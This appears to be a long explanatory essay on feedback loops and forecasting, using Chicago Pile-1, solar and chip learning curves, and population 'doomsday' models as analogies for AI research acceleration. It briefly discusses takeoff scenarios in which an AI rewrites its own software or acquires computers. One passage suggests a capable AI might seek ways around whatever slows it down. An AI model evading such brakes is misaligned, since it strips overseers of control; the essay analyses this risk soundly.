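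AI may change who needs to be in the cluster. Coding agents already do work that laboratories might once have given to junior staff, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month as of October 2026. That doesn't show that laboratories are hiring fewer juniors, but if they do, they save money now and train fewer of the senior people they will want to hire in ten years. If agents could do senior work by then, the shortage would matter less, and a laboratory's research capacity would depend more on how many agents its chips could run than on how many people it had attracted.

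## The first nuclear reactor: a loop measured before it took off

Nobody knows the gain of any AI feedback loop precisely, but physicists could estimate the gain of the first nuclear reactor to within half a percent before it took off. The reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a stack of graphite and uranium under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. A team led by Enrico Fermi started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction there on 2 December 1942.

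When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the fission releases two or three new neutrons. Some escape from the pile, other atoms absorb some, and the rest split more uranium. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of fissions that each fission causes in the next generation (it is unrelated to the constant k in the growth equation). A chain of fissions dies out if k is below 1 and keeps growing if k is above 1.

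### Whether it would work

A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so k rises with size towards a limit set by the materials. If that limit is below 1, no pile made from those materials can sustain a chain reaction, however large it is.

Fermi found a way to estimate the limit from a small pile. His group built a column of graphite and uranium, put a neutron source near the base, and measured how quickly the number of neutrons fell with height. They could calculate how quickly it would fall if leakage were the only cause. A slower fall meant that the material was producing more neutrons than it absorbed.

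The first large test, in September 1941, gave a limit of only 0.87. Herbert Anderson, a physicist on the team, recalls in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* (1974) that they could think of enough improvements in purity, density and layout to expect a value above 1. By July 1942, the team had learned enough from small piles to choose a design, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). Anderson's and Walter Zinn's groups built as many as 16 more small piles that autumn. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) gives the limits for the three main materials as about 1.03 for uranium oxide in ordinary graphite, 1.04 for oxide in purer graphite, and 1.07 for uranium metal. The team therefore knew, before they started to build the full-size pile, that a big enough one would work.

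### When it would start

A pile too small to sustain a chain reaction still multiplies the neutrons from its source. Each fission leads on average to k more, those lead to k², and so on, for a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k). The same formula gave the 2.3-fold speed-up for an AI research loop with a gain of 0.56. The pile multiplies its source neutrons by 10 when k is 0.90, by 20 when k is 0.95, and by 100 when k is 0.99.

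The count rises so steeply near the threshold that it is hard to extrapolate. Its inverse, 1 − k, is much easier to extrapolate because it falls to zero at the threshold. In the same three cases, the inverse is 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. A physicist can plot it against the size of the pile and extend the line to find where it reaches zero.

According to *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction* from UChicago News, Fermi began lecturing in September 1942 on the measurements that would show when the pile would go critical (k = 1). Construction started in November. Fermi used the few neutrons that uranium emits spontaneously as his neutron source. Every night the builders left an indium foil near the centre of the pile, where neutrons made it radioactive, and in the morning they measured its activity, A.

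Fermi also had to correct for the pile's growth. If the limit for the materials had been exactly 1, A would have risen with the square of the pile's effective radius, R, and R²/A would have stayed constant. He therefore plotted R²/A, which would reach zero only at the critical size. The table gives some of his readings. The last column comes from extending a straight line through each reading and the one in the row above.

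| Layers built | A (counts per minute) | R²/A | Layer at which the line reaches zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

Fermi drew a curve through the readings and put the critical size at about layer 56. The builders stopped after layer 57, and with all the neutron absorbers out, k was about 1.0006. Straight lines through the readings reach zero too soon because the real curve flattens. This error is on the safe side, since it puts the critical size too low, and it shrinks from more than eight layers to almost nothing as the pile grows.

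Fermi wrote his report after the event, so his table doesn't record what he predicted on each day. Anderson remembers that the estimates became "increasingly accurate" and that by the afternoon of 1 December the team expected layer 57 to be enough. The official history matches his account. According to Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success*, Zinn and Anderson were certain after that night's measurements that the pile would sustain itself once they withdrew the control rods.

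The threshold was much harder to predict from the raw count. Between layers 19 and 45 the count rose by a fairly steady 10 to 13 percent per layer, which looks like ordinary exponential growth. Extending the trend from the last nine of those layers would have predicted about 5,600 counts per minute at layer 57. The actual count passed that figure before layer 54, and at layer 57 the formula gave no upper limit for it. Fermi could predict the threshold because he knew which quantity had to reach zero.

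Measuring the whole pile also worked better than extrapolating from the small columns. Fermi compared the two and concluded that the columns had led to an underestimate of k by 0.003 or 0.004. The error mattered because k exceeded 1 by only about 0.05 even in an infinitely large pile. The column measurements implied a critical radius of about 367 centimetres instead of 355, which would have required about 10 percent more material. The designers had also left a generous margin. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official U.S. account published in 1945, the pile went critical at three quarters of the height required by the most cautious estimates.

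### How fast it would grow

The builders kept strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, in slots in the pile. Any one strip was enough to hold k below 1. On 2 December they removed all but one strip, then pulled the last out in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off, and Fermi used a slide rule to predict the next level from the previous ones. At the final step he expected the count to keep climbing, and it did.

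The pile responded slowly near the threshold. With one strip a centimetre from its critical position, the intensity took about four hours to change substantially. Just below the threshold, the count also took a long time to settle, so someone who stopped watching too early could have thought it was running away when it was going to level off.

The pile's reaction grew slowly because a small fraction of its neutrons arrived late. Fission releases most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, at once. About 0.6 percent come seconds or a minute later, when fragments of the split nuclei decay. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calculates that if we count only prompt neutrons, the pile's k was 0.9946 instead of 1.0006. Each delayed neutron therefore started a burst of prompt fissions that multiplied it about 185 times and then died out. The burst left behind enough unstable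 fragments to produce about 1.11 delayed neutrons, but the next burst could not start until those fragments decayed. Fermi found that the intensity doubled roughly every minute with all the cadmium out.

If k rises above about 1.006, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction without the delayed ones. Yudkowsky puts the doubling time at a tenth of a second for a pile whose prompt neutrons alone give a k of 1.0006. A graphite pile may be slower than that, but even a doubling time of one second would mean 60 doublings in a minute instead of one. A reactor therefore becomes too fast for people to control by hand at a gain only about half a percent higher than the gain at which the reaction first sustains itself.

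Slow chip production could limit the speed of AI feedback, as delayed neutrons do in a reactor. In the earlier example, software and chips accelerated only together, at a pace set by the slower chip loop. If the software loop's own gain rose above one, software could accelerate without waiting for new chips, and the delay would no longer be a safeguard. A forecaster would then need to know the gain of the fast loop separately from the gain of the whole system.

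### The comparison in writing on AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has used the pile to discuss AI since at least 2008, when his *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* contrasted a k of 0.9994 with one of 1.0006. Piles with these two values are almost identical, but the first levels off at about 1,700 times its source and the second keeps growing. He concluded that a smooth process can change its behaviour abruptly, and that someone who expected layer 57 to behave like layer 56 would have been in serious trouble.

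A reader replied in the comments that the story supports whoever has the better model, because Fermi succeeded by knowing exactly where the change would come. A general warning about surprises, the reader argued, doesn't show what is wrong with a particular forecast of slow AI progress. Another reader answered that those forecasts rested on rough historical comparisons rather than anything like Fermi's physics, though Yudkowsky hadn't produced a mathematical model either. Both points seem right. The pile shows that a process that looks smooth can have a threshold, but it gives no reason to think that AI is near one.

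In 2013 Yudkowsky used k to sort views about AI into three cases:

- In a "fizzle", k is well below 1. Each improvement in AI brings a smaller one, perhaps because performance rises only with the logarithm of the effort put in.
- In "combustion", k is slightly above 1, as he suggests it has been for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the growth rate.
- In an "explosion", the prompt k is far above 1, because an AI can rewrite its own software or get hold of more computers without waiting for new chip factories.

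He said he didn't intend the pile as an argument by analogy. He also doubted that anyone could predict an AI takeoff as exactly as Fermi predicted the pile's, and hoped only to find out which of the broad cases was more likely.

The comparison is easy to confuse with the jump in explosive power that nuclear weapons brought. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that the best explosive in 1945 was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, whereas no explosive in 1940 was even twice as powerful. That jump came from switching from chemical to nuclear energy. It has little to do with how a single pile behaves as it passes its critical size, so it isn't evidence that AI will improve abruptly.

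*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the pile stood in the middle of a city with no containment building. Arthur Compton, who ran the project, approved the site after hearing Fermi's analysis. He didn't ask the university's president, because he thought the president would have to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that understanding prevented a disaster, and that people understand AI far less well. They add that Fermi could have been wrong. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that was three times as powerful as they expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would be inert.

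### Where the comparison fails

Neutrons are interchangeable, so Fermi could count them. Yudkowsky conceded in a 2008 post that discoveries have no common unit, and that a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Burtsev's reproduction number for AI research is the nearest equivalent to k, but to measure it, researchers must decide how many small improvements equal one large one. Estimates for AI so far are much less precise than Fermi's. Forethought's range for the returns to software research is 0.4 to 3.6, while an error of 0.004 in k was enough to change the size of the pile noticeably.

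The pile was also a simpler loop than AI research. Its k depended on the materials, the size and the cadmium, and hardly at all on the number of neutrons already in it, so above the threshold that number grew exponentially at a constant rate. In AI research, the gain changes as capability rises, so a gain measured below the threshold might no longer hold when the loop reaches it.

Even for reactors, measurements at low power can miss effects that matter at high power. Fermi ran the Chicago pile at about half a watt on the first day and 200 watts ten days later, and mainly had to correct his measurements for changes in air pressure. When the first large plutonium reactor started up at Hanford in 1944, the reaction produced xenon, which absorbed so many neutrons that the reactor shut down. Fermi's Chicago measurements had been accurate, but the pile's power was too low for xenon to matter.

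Fermi could also change one thing at a time and undo it. His builders added a few layers, took a reading, and put the cadmium back before they went home. AI companies change their staff, chips, data and algorithms all at once, and competition gives them a reason to keep going while someone measures the effects. Yudkowsky also observes that a pile of uranium doesn't try to remove its own control rods. People who profit from a feedback loop in AI development may well look for ways around anything that slows it down, and so might a capable AI.

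## Solar panels and microchips: loops that followed steady trends

Fermi could predict when his pile would start because he understood the physics of its feedback loop. Solar panels and microchips also improve through feedback loops, in which cheaper or better products bring in more sales and research, which improve the products again. Nobody has a comparable theory of these loops, but both technologies followed steady trends for decades, and extending those trends would usually have given a reasonable forecast.

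### Wright's law and the production loop

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, proposed that the cost of an aircraft falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number built so far, doubles. The pattern holds roughly for many other products. If Z is cumulative production and c is a constant, Wright's law is

cost = c · Z^(−a)

A fall of 20 percent per doubling means that 2^(−a) is 0.8, so a is about 0.32.

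Moore's law began as a prediction by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Its general form is that the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each year, no matter how much of it people produce.

Wright's law creates a loop if lower prices raise sales. Suppose that prices follow costs and that yearly sales rise by b percent when the price falls by 1 percent. The loop gain is then ab, as in the data flywheel. With a at 0.32, production accelerates by itself only if a 1 percent price cut raises yearly sales by more than about 3.1 percent.

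That threshold varies a lot between products. The exponents behind this table come from Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*

| Product | Fall in cost per doubling | Value of b needed for a gain of one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard disks | 47% | 1.1 |
| Transistors | 44% | 1.2 |
| Memory chips | 38% | 1.5 |
| Solar panels | 23% | 2.6 |
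| Aluminium | 13% | 4.9 |
| Wind turbines | 5% | 14 |

Computer hardware looks close to the threshold. But these exponents reflect everything that made the product cheaper while production was growing, including progress in other industries. If production caused only part of the fall in price, the real thresholds are higher.

### Subsidies and falling prices

The price of solar panels fell from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars (Farmer and Lafond, 2015, *How predictable is technological progress?*). At the early prices, solar power was practical for little besides satellites, so the loop needed customers who would buy panels before they were competitive. Governments later created many of these customers. Germany, for example, guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000.

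A subsidy pushes the loop from outside by raising sales at any panel price. If b is 1 and a is 0.38, the value for solar panels in the table, a lasting subsidy that doubled sales at every price would eventually triple cumulative production, because the first extra sales would lower the price and lead to more. Panels would end up about 35 percent cheaper than without the subsidy. If the government then withdrew it, the industry would keep the experience it had gained, though this head start would matter less as production continued.

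How much of solar's growth came from subsidies and how much from falling prices depends on b. Over the 41 years of data that Lafond and colleagues used, panel prices fell by about 11 percent a year and cumulative production grew by about 37 percent a year. Three values of b fit those figures equally well:

| Value of b | Growth due to falling prices | Growth due to outside demand | Loop gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
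| 1 | 38% | 62% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 76% | 24% | 0.76 |
| 2.6 | 100% | 0% | 1 |

Outside demand includes the effects of subsidies, economic growth and concern about the climate. The last column assumes that experience caused the whole fall in price. Steady exponential growth could therefore come from a loop at the threshold with no outside help, or from a much weaker loop with an outside push that keeps growing, and we can't tell which from the trend alone.

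### Testing the formulas on past data

If the trend continues, a forecaster doesn't need to know the gain. Researchers test how often trends continue by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data available by some past year and comparing its predictions with what happened later.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law predicted best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that used only yearly production, to represent economies of scale, did worse over short periods. The researchers dropped one formula, which combined Wright's law with a time trend, because it fitted past data well but predicted badly.

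The choice between Wright's and Moore's laws matters little when cumulative production grows exponentially. As the researcher Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979, a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling of production is then also a fixed percentage fall per year. Nagy and colleagues found roughly exponential growth in production for almost every technology. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between formulas, so what someone is forecasting matters more than which law they use.

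Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how wrong a forecast was likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it moves by an average amount each year plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. They made over 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, using just six years of data for each and looking up to 20 years ahead. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

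τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from getting the trend itself wrong. For a forecast ten years ahead, the sum is 30 with five yearly changes and 13 with 33 of them.

The actual errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but were larger until Farmer and Lafond allowed for shocks that partly carry over into the next year. With that correction, their parameters for solar panels give these forecasts from 2013, in 2013 dollars per watt:

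| Year | Central forecast | 95 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.14 |

Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5 percent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They could therefore predict fairly safely that prices would fall, but the highest price in their 2030 range is more than 50 times the lowest. The range is this wide partly because solar prices rose above their trend for several years in the 2000s, which Nagy and colleagues attribute partly to more expensive materials.

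The later study by Lafond and colleagues extended the method to Wright's law, using 51 technologies. Forecasts based on Wright's law were only slightly better than those based on Moore's law, even though the test used the true future production, which a real forecaster would also have had to predict.

These tests probably make technology look somewhat more predictable than it is. The data come mostly from published studies of products that were getting cheaper, and Farmer and Lafond kept only those with a significant rate of improvement. Someone choosing between solar and nuclear power in 1960 wouldn't have known which would get cheaper and so qualify for the sample. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States later rose two- or threefold.

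### Separating experience from the passage of time

When production grows exponentially, no one can tell from the trend whether experience lowers costs or whether costs would have fallen anyway. Lower prices also raise production, so causation can run in the other direction. Researchers can avoid both problems by studying American production during the Second World War. Military need determined how much the country produced, with little regard to price, and production rose and fell sharply instead of growing steadily.

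Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, collected three sets of wartime data. The first records the labour needed to build 152 types of aircraft, ships and vehicles, some counted separately for each factory. The second has early and late unit costs for 523 military products, and the third has price indices for branches of the War Department. Ford began making one of the vehicles, an armoured car, in May 1943. Monthly output peaked at 400 that September and dropped by the following spring, but the hours of work per car kept falling, as expected if experience accumulates.

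Across the three datasets, a time trend common to all products accounted for 33, 60 and 54 percent of the average decline in cost, and experience accounted for the rest. The result for prices is the weakest, because the effect of experience disappears if each branch has its own time trend. The effect also varied widely between products. The study is still good evidence that buying more of something can make it cheaper, which is what a subsidy for solar panels relies on.

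It also suggests a limit on the gain of the solar loop. As long as outside forces didn't reduce demand, b can't be above 2.6, because falling prices would then explain more growth than occurred. The gain therefore can't exceed the share of the price decline that experience caused. If the wartime shares of 40 to 67 percent applied to solar panels, the gain would be at most 0.4 to 0.67. Wartime factories are only a rough guide to solar ones, but a gain of one would require a share of 100 percent, which seems unlikely. On this evidence, the solar loop amplified outside demand and would have faded without it.

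### Why official solar forecasts were too low

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, repeatedly underestimated the growth of solar power. Lafond and colleagues noted in 2017 that the professional literature, including a 2014 IEA report, generally assumed that growth in installations would slow, for reasons including intermittent sunlight and the difficulty of storing electricity. These obstacles were real, but forecasters couldn't tell from them when growth would slow, and they projected the slowdown too early.

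Forecasters who wrongly assume that growth will slow make a much larger error in sales than in price. At solar's historical growth rate, yearly sales would be 24 times as high after ten years, and the price would fall by about 70 percent. If yearly sales stayed flat instead, the price would fall by 45 percent under Wright's law. A forecaster who wrongly expected flat sales would therefore be too low on sales by a factor of 24, but too high on price by a factor of only 1.9. This is one reason to be careful about generalising from the hindcasts, which tested forecasts of cost and not the harder forecasts of how much people will install.

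The two errors can also reinforce each other. If forecasters assume panels will stay expensive, they project few sales, and few sales imply slow learning, which seems to justify the assumption about price. In fairness to the IEA, its main scenarios show what would happen under policies that governments have already adopted or announced. They aren't meant to predict new subsidies, which governments kept adding.

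A simple trend avoids some of these mistakes because it needs no separate assumptions about silicon prices, factory sizes, storage or policy. It includes the combined effect of past causes, and the good and bad surprises partly cancel out. Detailed models have to estimate each cause, often from a few years of data, and the failed formula in Nagy and colleagues' test shows that a better fit to the past can produce worse forecasts. Experts can also share a bias. They were too pessimistic about solar, while Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

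The hindcasts compared only simple formulas, though, and didn't include the IEA's models. They show that trends work reasonably well, but not how much better a trend is than a detailed model. Farmer and Lafond recommend using trends and expert judgement together.

### The research behind Moore's law

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a continuous growth rate of 35 percent a year. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

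To get this figure, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and divided the total by the wage of skilled workers. Other choices of which research to count give increases from 8-fold to 26-fold. With the 18-fold figure, progress per researcher fell by 6.8 percent a year.

These numbers determine β, the drag in Jones's growth equation. Research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year while transistor counts grew by 35 percent, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. With a fixed number of researchers, the loop gain is 1 − β, or 0.8. The trend stayed steady because growing research effort offset the fall in productivity. If effort had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have risen about 1,000-fold by 2014 instead of three-million-fold, and the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to eight.

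The increase in research may have been part of a loop, since better chips earned money that could pay for more research. Chip progress would sustain itself if each 1 percent rise in transistor counts raised research effort by 0.2 percent. The actual ratio was very close to that, as it had to be, because growth stays constant only when extra effort exactly offsets rising difficulty. If better chips caused all of the extra research, the gain was one. If some of it came from a growing economy or a larger supply of engineers, the gain was lower. The trend is consistent with both, as it is for solar panels.

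In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute the broader claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Using data on all US firms with employees, they found that patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017, and that a firm's patents predicted its growth about as well in recent decades as in earlier ones. They conclude that something other than a shortage of ideas has held growth back. Patents are only a partial measure of ideas, and their criticism is weaker for microchips, where Bloom and colleagues measured technical progress directly. Whatever the reason, each doubling came to require far more research.

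A β of 0.2 is low compared with the 3.4 that Bloom and colleagues estimate for the US economy as a whole. Research productivity in chips fell quickly mainly because the technology advanced so much. A β of 0.2 means that each doubling of research effort supported five doublings of transistor counts, in line with the starting figure in Forethought's estimate for the chip technology loop.

### What a steady trend can hide

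A trend predicts the pace of progress as long as the forces behind it keep growing as before, but it is much less useful once one of them changes. Suppose b is 1 for solar panels and the growth in outside demand halves. If experience had caused the whole price decline, the decline would eventually slow from a continuous rate of 12 percent a year to 6 percent. If experience had caused only half of it, the decline would eventually slow to about 10 percent. Past prices and sales would be the same in both cases, so they couldn't be used to choose between the forecasts.

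A real acceleration could also go unnoticed for a long time. In Farmer and Lafond's model, if the fall in solar prices suddenly doubled from 10 to 20 percent a year, the price would take about 32 years to leave the 95 percent range of a forecast made just before the change. If the rate tripled, it would take about five years. The range is wide because solar prices are noisy, and a change would show up sooner in a less noisy measure.

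A growth rate that looks constant may be rising slowly. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computer performance improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only over spans of 50 years or less. A forecaster with two decades of such data could assume a constant growth rate and still predict the next few years well.

Automating chip research would be a much larger change. If AI running on those chips did all the research, and research effort rose in proportion to the chips' performance, Jones's equation would give a gain of 1.8 instead of 0.8. Shortages of laboratory equipment and the time needed to build factories would reduce that number or slow the loop. But transistor counts from 1971 to 2014 would have given no sign of such a change, because people did the research throughout.

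## World population: a forecast of runaway growth that failed

Solar panels and microchips kept to their trends while the forces behind them kept growing. World population followed its trend for much longer, until one of the forces behind it stopped. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive.

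### The formula and its record

Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, because the animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, suggested that people differ because they can communicate and cooperate against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958:

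N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99

Here N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until the date when the formula gives an infinite population. The formula's typical error was about 7 percent. Because the exponent is close to one, population roughly doubles whenever the remaining time halves.

In the growth equation, the formula corresponds to a loop gain of 2.01, give or take 0.01. This is far above the threshold of one, so difficulty in measuring the gain does not explain why the forecast failed. The fitted date had a margin of error of 5.5 years. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), says the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

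The table compares the formula with estimates from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) and, for 2026, from *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1000 | 187 million | 265 million |
| 1500 | 362 million | 425 million |
| 1900 | 1.48 billion | 1.63 billion |
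| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.02 billion |
| 1970 | 3.28 billion | 3.69 billion |
| 1980 | 3.97 billion | 4.45 billion |
| 1990 | 5.03 billion | 5.33 billion |
| October 2026 | 2 trillion | 8.3 billion |

For three decades after publication, the formula's predictions looked slightly too low. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the predicted level in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. But the growth rate had already peaked, at 2.0 percent a year in the 1960s. It averaged about 1.8 percent in the 1980s, when the formula required 2.4 percent. Because population had started above the formula's curve, it stayed there for years after its growth rate fell below the required rate.

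### More people, more ideas

Michael Kremer, an economist, explained the curve with a loop of two links. The first runs from people to ideas. Inventing something costs the same however many people use it, and if everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. The level of technology, A, then grows at a rate proportional to population:

growth rate of A = c · N

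The second link runs from ideas back to people. Thomas Malthus argued that when better technology raises incomes, population grows until the extra mouths bring income back down. How far it grows depends on how much output depends on land, which is fixed. If land's share of output is a third, which Kremer calls a generous estimate, 1 percent better technology supports 3 percent more people. Combining the links gives

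growth rate of N = 3c · N

The yearly increase is therefore proportional to N², which is a loop gain of 2, almost exactly the 1960 result.

Kremer tested the relationship on data from a million years ago to 1990. The population growth rate was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. He also compared regions that had no contact with each other, and found that technology had advanced faster in those with more land and therefore more people. This comparison is stronger evidence for the first link than the world trend, which could have many causes. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested the second link and found that before 1500, societies with better land and technology were more densely populated but not noticeably richer.

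### The link that broke

In the fuller version of Kremer's model, population takes time to respond, so when technology speeds up, births can't keep pace and income per person rises. At low incomes, this lets more children survive. At higher incomes, people tend to have fewer children because their time is worth more, education matters more and women can earn more outside the home. Once average income is high enough for the second effect to outweigh the first, population growth slows while technology keeps improving.

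The feedback ended because new ideas stopped leading to more people, even though more people still produce more ideas. The elasticity of population with respect to ideas was about three in the simple model and fell to zero or below. Kremer's account fits the facts, but he published it about 30 years after growth had peaked. Nor can anyone use it to date the peak without already knowing the income at which families start to shrink.

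Von Foerster and colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. They mentioned ideas such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, reports that the global birth rate has roughly halved. China imposed limits on family size, but in much of the world people chose to have smaller families.

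Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that calling von Foerster's paper a failed prediction is unfair. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says it was a tongue-in-cheek argument for acting on population growth and an illustration of how extrapolation fails in self-regulating systems. Von Foerster's paper does state its conclusion conditionally, but the condition failed, and nothing in the fit indicated that it would.

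### Why the close fit gave no warning

A curve fitted to total population measures the combined strength of both links at the incomes people had in the past. It contains almost no information about how families behave when most of the world is richer.

Some of that information was already available in 1960 in data on individual countries. Birth rates in France and Britain had fallen a long way by the early twentieth century. This pattern did not show in the world total because medicine and sanitation were rapidly cutting death rates in poorer countries, where birth rates were still high. Someone who had studied how birth rates changed with income in each country would have had good reason to doubt the curve, but not enough information to predict when growth would start to slow.

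A simple limit based on birth rates could at least have shown the latest date by which the forecast would fail. In 1960 the world had around 35 births a year per 1,000 people. At that rate, population could grow by only 3.5 percent a year even if nobody died. The formula requires faster growth than that from about 1998, so the forecast had to fail by then unless birth rates rose.

Fermi's method can also be applied to these data. If population follows the formula, its inverse, 1/N, falls in nearly a straight line and reaches zero on the date of infinite population. Drawing a line through the first and last estimates of each decade in Kremer's data gives these dates:

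| Decade | Year in which the line reaches zero |
| --- | --- |
| 1930s | 2028 |
| 1940s | 2023 |
| 1950s | 2010 |
| 1960s | 2015 |
| 1970s | 2029 |
| 1980s | 2040 |

Fermi's estimates of when the pile would become critical settled on one layer, but these projected dates got earlier until the 1950s and then later. Under ordinary exponential growth, the date would move ten years later every decade. It moved 14 years later between the 1960s and the 1970s, so growth was slower than exponential. Anyone who repeated the calculation in 1980 could have seen that the feedback loop had changed, more than a decade before the total population fell below the forecast curve. But they would have detected the change only after it happened, and the calculations up to 1960 still suggested runaway growth.

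### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the same idea to gross world product, the total output of the world economy. His main estimate uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated the deviations as errors. Roodman instead made random shocks part of the process:

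growth rate of Y = s · Y^B + δ + random shock

Y is output, s and δ are constants, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the level of output. The shocks have lasting effects in this model. If an epidemic delays an invention, it also delays everything the invention would have made possible.

Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which is a loop gain of 1.55. From each observation, the model produces a probability distribution for the next, and most of the actual values fell near the middle of their distributions. In the model's projections, output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 10^−69. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, notes that the model gives a 50 percent chance that annual growth will reach 30 percent by 2043, whereas standard extrapolations give growth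 of about 3 percent or less.

By the time Roodman published the model, growth had already slowed in a way it did not predict. Without the shocks, the model's growth rate in any year is 1 divided by the product of B and the number of years left. In 2019, with 28 years left, that rate was about 6.5 percent a year. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, or grew about 3.7 percent a year. Even if growth began accelerating again from that lower rate, with the same B, the date would move from 2047 to about 2069. Roodman acknowledges that a model with several variables might better reproduce the stable growth of recent decades.

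Roodman also argues that the steady growth is the puzzle. US output per person has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, even though population growth, the most natural source of steady progress, has fallen to a quarter of its 1820s rate. In standard models, constant growth almost never occurs if every input to the economy comes from past output. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than it looks, and that it could accelerate, or collapse if it exhausts its natural resources.

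That conclusion is reasonable, but the 10^−69 shouldn't be taken as a forecast. The random shocks cover only good and bad luck under a fixed rule, not a change in the rule, such as families having fewer children as they get richer. Even a 10 percent chance that the rule has changed permanently outweighs all the uncertainty inside the model.

### Separate eras and uncertain data

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a different reading of the same history. He modelled output over two million years as three eras of exponential growth, hunting, farming and industry, each growing roughly a hundred times as fast as the one before. A similar jump from today's doubling time of about 19 years would make output double about every ten weeks.

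Hanson's model predicts steady growth within an era, so the steady growth since the Industrial Revolution needs no special explanation. But the estimate of when the next era will begin is based on only two earlier transitions, and growth within an era gives little warning of its end. Roodman points out that the model treats the beginnings of every era as already present among our ape-like ancestors, growing at different rates until each became large enough to notice. He adds that an endless sequence of ever faster eras would also lead to infinite output.

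We need good data on growth before 1500 to tell whether it followed a smooth hyperbola or went through separate eras. Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI's long-term effects, argued in 2020 that the data are too poor. He thought growth may have stayed slow throughout the farming era, without steadily accelerating, and then jumped around the Industrial Revolution.

Kremer's own table partly supports Garfinkel. Population grew by an average of 0.07 percent a year from 4000 to 1000 BCE and by 0.06 percent a year from year 1 to 1500. The later population was more than ten times as large, so under Kremer's simple rule it should have grown more than ten times as fast. Plagues and wars explain part of the shortfall, but their influence also means that the early data do little to constrain the curve. Much of the statistical fit comes from the acceleration after 1500.

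The estimates are also less independent than they look. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) explains that the economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on one 1978 population atlas for the period before 1500. Kremer used the same atlas. DeLong's *Estimating World GDP* (1998) took Kremer's population figures and, in one version, calculated early incomes by assuming a constant relationship between income and population growth. Testing the loop on those incomes would partly test DeLong's assumption.

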